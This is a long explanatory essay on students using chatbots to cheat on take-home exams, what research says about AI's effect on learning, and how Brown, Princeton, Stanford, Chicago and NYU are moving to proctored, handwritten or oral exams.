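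The class was unusual partly because of who signed up. The syllabus announced take-home exams, and enrollment roughly tripled. Modi said that many of his friends at Princeton now avoid courses with take-home exams, presumably because they don't want to compete with people using AI. If Brown students think similarly, the format attracted students who planned to cheat and put off those who didn't.

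A calculation with invented rates shows how much this could matter. Suppose 30 students would have taken the course anyway, and a quarter of them, 7 or 8 people, cheated. If three-quarters of the other 56 cheated, that adds 42, for a total of about 50. Serrano's figure could therefore be right even if his usual students were no more dishonest than Harvard seniors say they are. Some of the extra students probably had innocent reasons for avoiding a classroom that spring, so three-quarters may be too high.

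The exam also made cheating more tempting. It was harder than usual and counted for a large part of the grade, and a student who couldn't find a proof had little to write down. A chatbot could apparently get nearly everything right. Weekly homework gives students many more chances to cheat but less to gain from each answer.

Confusion about the rules probably made little difference. The Brown Daily Herald's *Student safety, divorce and AI* (2026) reports on a poll of 1,275 Brown undergraduates less than two weeks after the midterm. Only one in four thought students should be allowed to use AI on problem sets, and fewer thought so for exams. There is no good estimate of how many Brown students cheat with AI.

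The 58 percent therefore shouldn't be applied to college students in general, or even to those at Brown. It is a better guide to cheating on other hard, unsupervised exams that a chatbot can do well on, especially when students know the format before they enroll. Suspicious results also turn up elsewhere. Jacob Shelley, who teaches health law at Western University in Canada, told Fortune that 8 percent of one class got perfect scores on the multiple-choice part of a final exam, while many students struggled with the essays or wrote about things he hadn't taught. He said that had never happened in 20 years of teaching.

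Serrano also had an unusually good chance of noticing the cheating. The average of 96 was far above the midterm's usual range, and the strange proof gave his graders something to check. Harvard's 2026 seniors reported a median grade average of 3.9 out of 4. In an essay course where nearly everyone already gets an A, the average would hardly change even if half the class used AI.

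## Whether relying on AI weakens learning and thinking

When Serrano said "We stop thinking", he meant that people will get worse at thinking if they let AI do their work. According to The Next Web, he regards the gap between his own class's two exams as a warning about what AI is doing to learning.

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to a tool. Stanford Report's *What happens to learning when AI does the thinking for us?* (2026) gives the calculator as the classic example, but also includes counting on one's fingers. Offloading is often useful because it leaves people more time for the important parts of a task. The Stanford researchers in the article worry more about AI because it can take over the entire task.

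### The case against heavy reliance

People learn to write proofs mostly by trying to write them, and getting stuck is part of how they learn. A student who gets the proof from a chatbot misses that practice. Guilherme Lichand, who teaches at Stanford's Graduate School of Education, told Stanford Report that if a student delegates a task completely and never spends time thinking about it, "then there's no learning". Scott Anthony, a business professor at Dartmouth, compares it to taking a forklift to the gym. You can lift the weight that way, "but that's not the point," he says in *‘They’ll lose their humanity’* (Lichtenberg, 2025).

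In January 2026 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, published a report that makes the same case about schools. Roytburg (2026), in *Teachers decry AI as brain-rotting junk food for kids*, describes the report's main concern as a feedback loop in which students hand work to AI, get better grades and so rely on it more. The report also contrasts students with professionals, who mostly use AI for work they already know how to do. An economist who has a chatbot write a routine proof could still write it herself, but a student may never have learned how.

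The Brookings researchers drew on hundreds of interviews and more than 400 studies. One teacher told them that students "can't reason". Teachers know their students well, but they can't see how those students would have turned out without AI.

### The case for teaching with AI

In *A college student's perspective on using AI in class*, Maximilian Milovidov, a freshman at Columbia University, describes a writing course that required students to use AI. Students brought their own ideas and outlines, gave their drafts to a chatbot, and explained why they accepted or rejected each suggestion. Under what his professor called the "friend test", students may get comments on a draft from a chatbot, as they might from a friend, but neither should write it for them.

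Milovidov accepts that offloading weakens understanding if students treat a chatbot as an oracle. But he thinks a chatbot can also be a study partner that writes practice questions and suggests counterarguments, and that this help matters most to students who can't afford a private tutor. The chatbot's versions of his own essays were so bland that he became "weirdly proud" of his messy paragraphs, and he says the experience taught him more about how he writes than any closed-book essay had.

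He argues that AI may automate entry-level work, so graduates need to know how to work alongside it. This is a good reason to teach with AI in some courses but a weaker reason to do so in all of them, because someone who can't tell a valid proof from an invalid one will have trouble supervising an AI that writes proofs.

Milovidov and Serrano disagree less than it might seem. Serrano thinks AI could help students learn, and a student who used ChatGPT to write their midterm answers would fail the friend test even if the exam had been open-book.

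### The calculator comparison

Roy Lee, whom Columbia suspended after he built a tool for cheating in job interviews, now runs an AI company called Cluely. In its manifesto, which Roytburg quotes, the company admits that its product is cheating but adds, "so was the calculator. So was spellcheck. So was Google." Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* makes the argument more carefully. It says that earlier fears that writing would ruin memory and calculators would ruin math did not come true, and that schools should therefore ask under what conditions AI helps students learn rather than whether it is good or bad.

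These false alarms are a reason to doubt the gloomiest predictions about AI. But a calculator usually does one step of a problem, and the user still has to work out which calculation to do. It would have been almost useless on Serrano's midterm, where the hard part was finding an argument, while a chatbot could apparently do the whole exam.

Calculators may also have done little harm because schools commonly teach arithmetic first and control when students may use them. That history supports restricting AI while people are learning a subject and letting them use it freely afterward. Skills that machines have long had can still matter for later subjects, since a student who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra.

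### When AI does the practice

The best-known experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in fall 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms practiced math in four 90-minute sessions. One group had no AI, another had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and a third had a "tutor" version that gave teacher-prepared hints instead of solutions. All the students then took an exam without AI.

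During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot got grades 48 percent higher than students without AI, and those with the tutor got grades 127 percent higher. On the exam, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those without AI. The tutor group did about as well as students without AI, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

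The 17 percent is relative, so if the group without AI had averaged 60, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, list the loss as 0.19 standard deviations, a unit based on the spread of students' scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of that size would move a middle-ranked student to about the 42nd percentile. That is a real loss, but the two groups' scores would still mostly overlap.

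The AI tutor more than doubled practice grades without improving exam scores. Grades earned with AI can therefore be a poor measure of what students have learned, which was also the problem with Serrano's midterm. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect after only 10 to 15 minutes. They recruited 1,222 adults online for three experiments and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?" The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

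| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those who had copied the assistant's answers. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a pretest taken without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipped problems in that experiment was small enough to be due to chance.

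In the second experiment, 61 percent of people with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as people without AI. This suggests that hints are harmless, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and better or keener ones were probably less likely to ask for answers. Those who had the assistant but said they never used it solved 89 percent, far more than the people who never had it, though neither group had help.

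Participants also got the same pay no matter how many problems they solved, so some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant. Liu and colleagues tested participants immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would have lasted even a few hours.

In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary coursework. They analyzed 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, an online math platform, by students from fifth grade to college. Some problems were plain text, while others used graphs, which are harder to enter into a chatbot. After ChatGPT came out, older students spent less time on the text problems when nobody was supervising them. On later supervised questions, their odds of answering the text problems correctly fell by about 25 percent relative to the graph problems. A drop of that size would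 take a student from 80 percent correct to 75 percent.

Nobody saw these students use a chatbot, and something else could have made text problems harder for them. But AI use is a better explanation than weaker reading, because weak readers would normally need more time on a text problem, not less.

### The MIT essay study

A 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, did much to spread the fear that AI harms the mind. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had 55 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, and recorded their brain activity, which was lower in people who had more help. Of the ChatGPT users, 83 percent couldn't quote anything from their own essay, compared with 11 percent of the others. In a later session, some of the ChatGPT users had to write without it, and their brains seemed less engaged than those of people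 who had worked without tools from the start. The researchers called this "cognitive debt".

According to Lichtenberg, Vitomir Kovanovic and Rebecca Marrone of the University of South Australia objected that the group without tools had done the task unaided three times, while the ChatGPT group had done so only once. People usually get better at a task with practice. The ChatGPT group's one unaided attempt was slightly better than the other group's first.

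This seriously weakens the claim about cognitive debt. When both groups were new to writing unaided, the people who had used ChatGPT showed no sign of damage. They had missed some practice, which is bad for learning, but they can make up that practice later.

The objection doesn't affect the result about quotations. That result is less alarming than it sounds, because people don't usually remember sentences they didn't write, but it does show that handing in an essay is poor evidence that a student has thought about its contents.

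### When AI explains

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published the broadest review so far, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. Of the 1,686 papers they collected, only 52 had strong evidence about cause and effect, and 42 of those concerned students' use of AI. Among the 868 most recent additions, 201 were randomized trials or similar studies, but only 32 met the reviewers' standard. Despite the review's title, much of the evidence comes from colleges.

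The reviewers conclude that AI is more likely to help students when they use it to understand material than when they have it produce work for them, though neither use has consistent effects. The harm from having AI produce work lasted in a study of 85 Brazilian business students, where those who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT scored lower than the rest on a surprise test 45 days later. They had spent 3.2 hours on the presentation, compared with 5.8 for the others, so some of the difference may come from studying for fewer hours.

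Contractor and Reyes found the opposite effect in an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They then took a supervised test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use AI for the essay averaged about 63 percent, compared with 56 percent for the others, and were still about 5 points ahead a week later. The first test had only five questions, so the advantage on it was about a third of a question per student.

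The Middlebury students had an ordinary chatbot, like the Turkish students who learned less, but they used it most often to explain concepts. They spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. Students who mainly had it draft their essays wrote better ones that day, but the advantage was gone a week later. The Middlebury students were also mostly learning facts and concepts, while the Turkish students were learning to solve problems, which is closer to the work in Serrano's course.

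Two trials in the Stanford review involved mathematical proofs, which makes them especially relevant to ECON 1170:

- In a semester-long discrete math course with 155 students, AI feedback on proofs and access to a math chatbot improved homework but had no significant effect on exams without AI.
- In a shorter trial with 169 students, those who got AI feedback on their proofs scored about 11 points higher than those who evaluated their own.

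Neither found that feedback made students worse at proofs. The first is another warning against reading much into good homework.

Giving students the answer can sometimes teach them more than withholding it. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation learned more than those who first got encouragement and hints. An explanation can teach a student who reads it carefully, but many students who ask for answers may not.

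Students also can't easily judge whether AI has helped them. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who had used AI rated their later unaided work as more successful than a comparison group rated theirs, but did not perform reliably better. People who scored higher with AI tended to score somewhat lower without it.

Some summaries of the research are much more favorable to AI, but they deserve less trust. They are meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies and are only as good as those studies. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports on a review that found fatal flaws in recent favorable meta-analyses, and the National Education Policy Center notes that the publisher Springer Nature has retracted one about ChatGPT. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* covers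 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses and presents strong evidence of severe publication bias, meaning that studies with impressive results are more likely to get published. Alarming results may also be more likely to get published, so the studies that found harm need the same caution.

### What the Brown scores add

The low final scores suggest that many of Serrano's students hadn't learned the material. They don't show that AI was the cause, because no similar group of students took the same course that spring without AI. Earlier classes are a poor comparison because they were much smaller and had signed up for classroom exams.

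AI could have lowered the scores in more than one way. Students who used it for homework all semester would have missed a lot of practice, as the Turkish students did. Others may have hardly studied because they expected to use it on a take-home final, but they would have done just as badly if they had been counting on a friend's help. Only the first case resembles what the experiments tested. Students who used a chatbot only on the midterm would have missed just a few hours of practice.

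The size of the drop also suggests something else was involved. A 17 percent loss, like the one in Turkey, would reduce even the previous low of 65 to only about 54, but Serrano's class averaged 48.6. A semester of relying on AI could do more harm than four practice sessions with it, but the difference could also come from a weaker class or from students who didn't study.

### Poorer learning and lasting loss

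A student who leaves ECON 1170 knowing almost nothing about social choice theory can still think well about other things, and could learn the theory the following year. The word "idiots" implies a lasting and general loss of the ability to think, which none of the experiments above measured.

People who rely on AI might lose abilities they already have, or young people might never develop them. Sendfull's *ep. 89. Cognitive Offloading to AI* draws this distinction in discussing an Australian report on AI in schools, which is mainly about abilities that students never build. Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026) uses "cognitive stunting" for the second worry and calls for ways to track children's development as they use AI.

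The evidence that relying on AI makes people lose existing skills is thin. One study measured how often doctors found growths called adenomas in colonoscopies done without AI. The rate was 28.4 percent before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterward. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that other things may have changed over the same period. Even if AI caused the whole decline, these doctors got worse at one visual task, which is much narrower than the ability to reason.

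Small losses could still add up. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get used to answers in seconds start to find unaided work more tiring, and so turn to AI more often. If that is right, someone who relies on AI for years might lose the habit of working through hard problems in any subject. But people might also adjust, or put the effort they save into other difficult work. To find out, researchers would have to follow people with different AI habits for years and regularly test them, without AI, on unfamiliar kinds of problems. They would also have to allow for the possibility that people who dislike thinking hard use AI more in the first place.

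## The return to supervised and handwritten exams

Professors have to grade this year's students before anyone knows what years of relying on AI would do to people's thinking. Serrano told Gioino that the take-home exam is "a thing of the past", and he no longer counts weekly homework toward grades in his courses. Other universities have also moved toward supervised exams, some of them handwritten.

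### Brown's economists

Bobby Pakzad-Hurson, an assistant professor of economics at Brown, has no plans to set take-home exams after hearing about Serrano's class. He told The Brown Daily Herald he didn't see how "any faculty member could have any confidence in a take-home exam". His own students had been handing in perfect homework and then doing poorly on tests, so he made homework a smaller part of the grade.

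If homework counts for 20 percent of the grade, a student who would honestly score 70 on it but gets 100 with a chatbot gains 6 points on the final mark. At 5 percent the gain is 1.5 points, and at zero, the weight Serrano chose, there is none. But if homework doesn't count, students also lose no marks by skipping it, and in a course on proofs they get most of their practice from homework.

Sylvia Kuo's experience suggests that lowering the stakes of homework doesn't end AI use. She grades homework on effort, so a correct answer earns nothing extra, yet she still sees "weird answers" worked out in terms she never taught. Students may want to save time. Her exam scores have also fallen in the last year. Her exams have stayed roughly the same for more than a decade, which makes her comparison cleaner than Serrano's in that respect, but she gave no figures, and one weak year could have other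 causes.

Their colleague Rajiv Vohra said AI doesn't appear to be a problem with in-person exams. He and Kuo can both be right, because supervision can stop students from using a chatbot during the exam but can't make up for what they failed to learn beforehand.

### Princeton

Princeton's change differs from Serrano's because its students were already taking many exams in classrooms, but with no staff watching. Under an Honor Code dating from 1893, they signed a pledge not to cheat and promised to report anyone who did. On May 11, 2026, the faculty voted to have instructors supervise all in-class exams from July 1. *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports that only one person voted against it. The Honor Code remains, as does the student-run Honor Committee that judges alleged violations.

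*Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026), the proposal sent to the faculty, explains why the old system was failing. AI on a small device makes cheating easier and is hard for classmates to notice. Students who notice it often report it anonymously because they fear being shamed on social media, and the committee struggles to investigate anonymous reports. Professors had also turned many take-home exams into classroom exams, so more grades depended on students policing one another.

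The new proctors watch without interfering. If they suspect cheating, they write down what they saw, report it to the Honor Committee and may later testify. Jarrett and Gordin accept that this won't eradicate cheating but expect it to deter a significant amount. They also think an extra witness could help the committee avoid clearing students who cheated or finding against innocent ones.

Students were more divided than the proposal suggests. It mentions a survey in which a majority favored proctoring or didn't mind it. Bonette reports that 50.1 percent of the 806 students surveyed were in favor and 44.9 percent were opposed. According to Entrepreneur's *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years*, Nadia Makuc, who led the Honor Committee in 2025–26, thinks most students support the change because it relieves them of turning in their peers. The committee had handled about 60 cases in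 a year, and she suspected that many more never reached it.

Several alumni responded to Bonette's article with dismay. Randy Evans, from the class of 1969, wrote that proctoring implies "we expect Princeton students to cheat". In The Daily Princetonian's *Can honor survive the 21st century?* (2026), Frank Strasburger argues that the main issue is what kind of community students are willing to live in, more than where or how they take exams. But besides honesty, Princeton's code called for students to inform on their classmates, and someone who would never cheat could reasonably want a proctor to do that instead.

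The early figures can't show whether proctoring works. In late September, The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) covered statistics released just as proctors were returning, so they mostly describe the period before proctoring. Cipriano's article gave an earlier count of 14 findings of unauthorized outside material on in-person exams in 2020–25, twice as many as in the previous five years.

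Future case numbers will be hard to interpret too, because proctors should both deter cheating and catch more of the cheating that remains. If proctoring cut the number of cheaters from 100 to 50 but raised the share reported from 10 to 30 percent, reports would rise from 10 to 15.

### Stanford

Stanford had also relied on students to report one another. Its Faculty Senate voted unanimously on April 23, 2026, to permit proctoring of in-person exams, after a pilot that began in 2024. Instructors in the pilot said proctoring helped them assess learning and reduced students' frustration, according to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026). These are the instructors' impressions, and the article does not compare scores.

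Unlike Princeton, Stanford lets departments and instructors decide whether to proctor exams, under a rule that took effect on September 1. *Updates to Stanford's Policy on Proctoring* recommends that all sections of a course take the same approach. According to AACRAO, the American association of university registrars and admissions officers, Middlebury College's economics department decided to proctor its exams in 2014, before ChatGPT. A proposal to introduce proctoring across the college failed in December 2025.

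Some Stanford courses have also returned to paper. Last year, one course in COLLEGE, the university's required liberal education program, replaced a take-home essay with a blue book exam, handwritten in a paper booklet. *COLLEGE and PWR implement new policies* (Weiner, 2026) reports that the program now recommends screen-free classes and has added reading quizzes. Another COLLEGE course will require students to write responses in class with pencil and paper this winter.

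Jay Hamilton, Stanford's vice provost for undergraduate education, said students proposed the quizzes, "low-stakes, understanding checks every week", when the university asked them how to reduce AI use.

Stanford is also reconsidering the penalty. A student who loses credit for cheating can retake the course for full credit, and the transcript then shows only that they repeated it. Schmidt (2026) reports in *Faculty Senate reviews AI disciplinary policy* that Larry Marshall, the interim head of the office that handles violations, asked the senate in October to study this rule. He warned that AI cheating will continue if the university suggests that it isn't a "big deal". Proctoring makes cheaters more likely to be caught, but it deters students less if the penalty is light. The current penalty isn't trivial, though, because repeating a course takes months of work.

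### Chicago's law school

The University of Chicago Law School has gone further by restricting devices in lessons as well as exams. Under a pilot for 2026–27, first-year students may not use laptops, tablets or phones in their nine core courses. They take the exams for these courses in class, without the internet, electronic files or apps, according to the ABA Journal. The exams need not be handwritten, since a computer can block everything except the exam.

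Professors at the University of Chicago Law School teach these courses partly by questioning students about cases in front of the class, which works badly if a chatbot supplies the answers. William Hubbard, who chairs the school's AI committee, thinks students learn because the work is difficult. "The whole point is to do things the hard way," he says in *Law Schools Tell Students to Put AI Away* (Waldmeir, 2026). The school also argues that first-year students are the least able to judge whether AI's output is any good.

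The University of Chicago Law School's plan, *Rethinking Legal Education in the AI Era* (2026), includes teaching students to use AI responsibly, and the school already offers advanced courses on AI and the law. Many schools follow a similar sequence with calculators, teaching students to do the work themselves first. The university also formed a partnership with the AI company Anthropic in June (Speck, 2026, in *Hubbard*).

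TechSpot reports that individual professors had tested device bans before the University of Chicago Law School acted, and that they and their students were positive about the results. In October, the school published incoming students' views in *What Role Should AI Play in Legal Education?* (2026). One was "excited about the prohibition", while another hoped AI would help turn class notes into outlines, which the classroom ban doesn't prevent. The school chose which comments to print, so they are weak evidence of how popular the ban is. No results from the first exams seem to have come out yet.

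### The case for supervision

Fairness is the reason professors give most often. Daniel Notterman, a molecular biologist at Princeton, told Cipriano that he gave up a take-home midterm his students had enjoyed because it wasn't fair if some used AI and others didn't. He called it "a matter of equity" and now uses blue books. With a supervised exam, honest students don't have to choose between following their principles and keeping their rank in the class.

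Supervision spares students another hard choice. Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, who co-chaired the group behind Stanford's pilot, said the old rules put an "unsustainable moral burden" on students, who felt they had to either cheat to keep up or report their classmates. Supervision also makes grades more believable to people outside the university. Horowitch (2026), in *How AI Killed a 133-Year-Old Princeton Tradition*, argues that a diploma is meaningless if employers can't trust that graduates learned something.

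The available comparisons suggest that scores on unsupervised work have become a worse guide to what students know. Hamilton said Stanford students' problem set scores have improved while their final exam scores have dipped, and Pakzad-Hurson described the same pattern at Brown. The study of the ALEKS math platform found something similar on supervised questions. But some of the gap may come from students who used AI in ways their professors allow, and homework and exams also differ in other ways.

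A university could measure the difference more directly by randomly assigning half of a class to take an exam at home and the other half to take it in a supervised room, with the same questions and time limit. If the home group averaged 90 and the room group 65, the 25-point gap would reflect cheating plus any advantage from working somewhere comfortable. None of these universities seems to have published such a test. Counting the marks would be unfair, but students might not try very hard on an exam that didn't count.

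### What supervised exams lose

Serrano told Gioino that he misses being able to "challenge students a little more" with take-home exams. A professor can fit a long problem into a three-hour exam by breaking it into steps, but choosing the steps is often the hardest part, so the exam tests something easier.

One compromise is to let students work on a hard problem at home without credit, then change one of its assumptions in a supervised exam. Students who understood the original proof would know which step no longer holds, while memorizing the solution would help much less. The exam still wouldn't show whether a student could have found the original proof alone.

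Essays and research projects are even harder to move into an exam room. Michael Brinley, a historian at Princeton, has replaced the essays in his Soviet history class with quizzes, an oral midterm and an in-person final. His colleague David Bell gave up a take-home midterm paper but kept the final research paper, which he called "too important an assignment to get rid of". Bell is relying on trust for that paper, as Serrano did for his midterm, though a professor can ask to see research work at more stages.

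Timed exams also favor some students over others. Clay Shirky, New York University's vice provost for AI and technology in education, supports blue books and oral exams but concedes that they may benefit people who are "good at thinking quickly, not students who are good at thinking deeply". *Colleges should go 'medieval' on students to beat AI cheating* (Ma, 2025) describes his argument. Anxious students can also do badly for reasons unrelated to the subject. Serrano tried a take-home exam after the shooting because of this concern, which is still reasonable despite his students' suspected cheating.

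Some disabled students need more time, a quiet room or a computer. Stanford has a testing center for these students, but Poehlmann, who teaches very large courses, called the arrangements "a huge ask on faculty" and wanted the center to expand faster. If 9 students in a class of 86 need a separate room or extra time, someone has to find the room and supervise them separately.

Chicago's device ban makes exceptions for disabilities, according to MeriTalk SLG, but a student who is the only one with a laptop effectively discloses their disability to the class. The Daily Journal's *University of Chicago Law bans laptops, phones in 1L core courses* reports that the school also lets professors appoint "scribes" to take notes electronically. That should make a laptop less conspicuous, and it could reduce the number of students who need an exception.

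Dropping homework from the grade also makes each exam more important. If luck typically moves a student's score on one exam by 10 points in either direction, it typically moves the average of four such exams by only 5 (10 ÷ √4). Stanford's quizzes help reduce this error and give students a reason to keep up with the work. But ten weekly quizzes for 86 students make 860 papers, which would take more than 14 hours to mark even at one minute each.

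### What a proctor can miss

Paper exams alone don't keep students from using AI. Makuc said that students on a laptop could switch to another window, while those writing in blue books used phones under their desks or in the bathroom. Proctors can watch for phones under desks, but they have less control over what students do in the bathroom.

Svrluga describes newer devices that are harder to spot, including ordinary-looking calculators with cameras and AI, and glasses that can secretly supply answers. Banning calculators would do little harm in a course like ECON 1170, where the work is mostly proofs. Glasses are a harder problem because many students need them to read the exam, and inspecting every pair will upset people who have done nothing wrong.

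Supervision makes cheating harder and riskier, but not impossible. A student who wanted help on Serrano's midterm needed only a free chatbot and privacy. In a supervised room, they would need special equipment and would risk being seen using it. That should deter many people who cheat only when it is easy, but probably not someone who has planned it for weeks.

### Other ways to test students

Professors who want to keep longer assignments have several alternatives. The table shows the estimated extra staff time each would take, apart from ordinary marking, for a class the size of Serrano's. The 25 minutes for an oral exam is the average from a trial at New York University. The other times are assumptions.

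| Method | What it mainly measures | Extra staff time for 86 students |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised three-hour exam, two proctors | What students can do alone under time pressure | 6 hours |
| Oral defense of written work, 15 minutes each | Whether students understand what they handed in | About 22 hours |
| Full oral exam, 25 minutes each | Understanding and quick reasoning | About 36 hours |
| Records of the writing process, 10 minutes each | How the work developed | About 14 hours |
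| Task that permits AI | How well students direct and judge AI | Little, apart from designing it |
| AI-run oral exam, 5 minutes of checking each | Understanding and quick reasoning | About 7 hours, plus setting it up |

With an oral defense, instructors can still assign an essay or a hard problem, but the student must also discuss the work with them. A student could prepare by studying a chatbot's proof, as one of David Friedman's readers feared, but would at least have learned the proof. The method is therefore better at ensuring that students understand the work than at establishing who did it.

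A professor could save time by interviewing a random quarter of the class. Twenty-two interviews would take about five and a half hours. If an interview exposed four out of five students who hadn't done their own work, a cheater would have a 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 percent, chance of being caught. In the earlier example, where cheating gained a student 10 and the penalty was 50, that chance is just high enough to stop cheating from being worthwhile. Random selection also avoids singling out students because their work seems too good, though the professor still needs a fair way to judge a nervous answer.

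Drafts, notes and a document's editing history can show how an essay took shape. They are useful for discussing the work with a student but weaker as proof, since someone can copy out a chatbot's text a little at a time. They also require a professor to read much more than the final essay, and honest writers who plan mostly in their heads may have few notes or drafts to show.

Instructors don't need to detect AI use in tasks that permit it. Nap-yin Lau, a Princeton alumnus who teaches history, described one such task in a response to Cipriano's article. He has AI answer a question first, then grades students on their criticisms, their further questions and the final answer they reach with its help. This suits a course meant to teach people to supervise AI, but it would be a poor test of whether a student can prove a theorem. Such tasks also get harder to design as AI makes fewer mistakes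 for students to find.

Permitting AI doesn't necessarily lead students to use it well, either. Shirky once advised professors to encourage "engaged" uses, such as exploring ideas and getting feedback, but found that students kept using it to write papers and skip the reading. He now also recommends required office hours. Hamilton said fewer students now come to office hours at Stanford. One explained that Anthropic's chatbot Claude is available at 11:30 at night and "doesn’t judge me."

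Panos Ipeirotis, a data scientist at New York University's business school, tried to make oral exams cheaper by having AI conduct them. After noticing suspiciously good assignments in late 2025, he had begun questioning students at random in class, and some couldn't explain basic choices in their own work. *NYU professor creates AI exams to ‘fight fire with fire’* (Norton, 2026) reports that an AI voice program then questioned 36 students about their projects and course material for an average of 25 minutes each, and three other AI programs graded the transcripts.

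The shortest exam lasted nine minutes and earned the highest mark, 19 out of 20. Most students agreed that the exam tested their understanding, but they found it more stressful, and 57 percent wanted to go back to written exams. Ipeirotis concluded that "the concept works" but the execution needs improvement.

At 25 minutes each, the 36 conversations saved human examiners 15 hours. Someone still has to make sure that students aren't reading answers from another screen, and if a university lets AI decide grades, people need to check those grades. As an experiment, Princeton's physics department had Claude mark final exams in an introductory course, while staff graded the same exams by hand for the actual results. The Daily Princetonian's *Physics department concludes AI grading experiment, shares mixed results* (2026) reports some inconsistencies between the two sets of marks. AI could still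 flag papers for a second look, but that saves less time than having it do the marking.

### How quickly to adapt

Laurent Lessard told Svrluga that professors have to adapt quickly or they won't understand what AI can do or how students are using it. He said students will use it "whether you know about it or not."

Bell's research paper illustrates the danger of relying on what AI can't do. In October 2025 he told Cipriano that AI could write a B-level paper but not an A-level one, and that ambitious students would realize this. Even if he was right then, a course built on that limit needs checking whenever a better model comes out. A ban on devices in the exam room should last longer because it doesn't depend on how capable chatbots are, though camera glasses show that it may need updating too.

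Universities can't move as fast as Lessard wants individual professors to. Stanford spent about two years on its pilot. Princeton's new rule took effect less than three months after the first committee vote, but the university left some details, such as the number of proctors for a large room, until later. Changing the rules in the middle of a course also has a drawback, since Serrano's students had signed up expecting a take-home final.

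A professor can test each exam on a current chatbot before giving it to students, without waiting for a committee. Serrano's graders tested his midterm on ChatGPT only after reading the odd answers. If they had done so before March 5, he would have known that ChatGPT could answer much of the exam while there was still time to change it.
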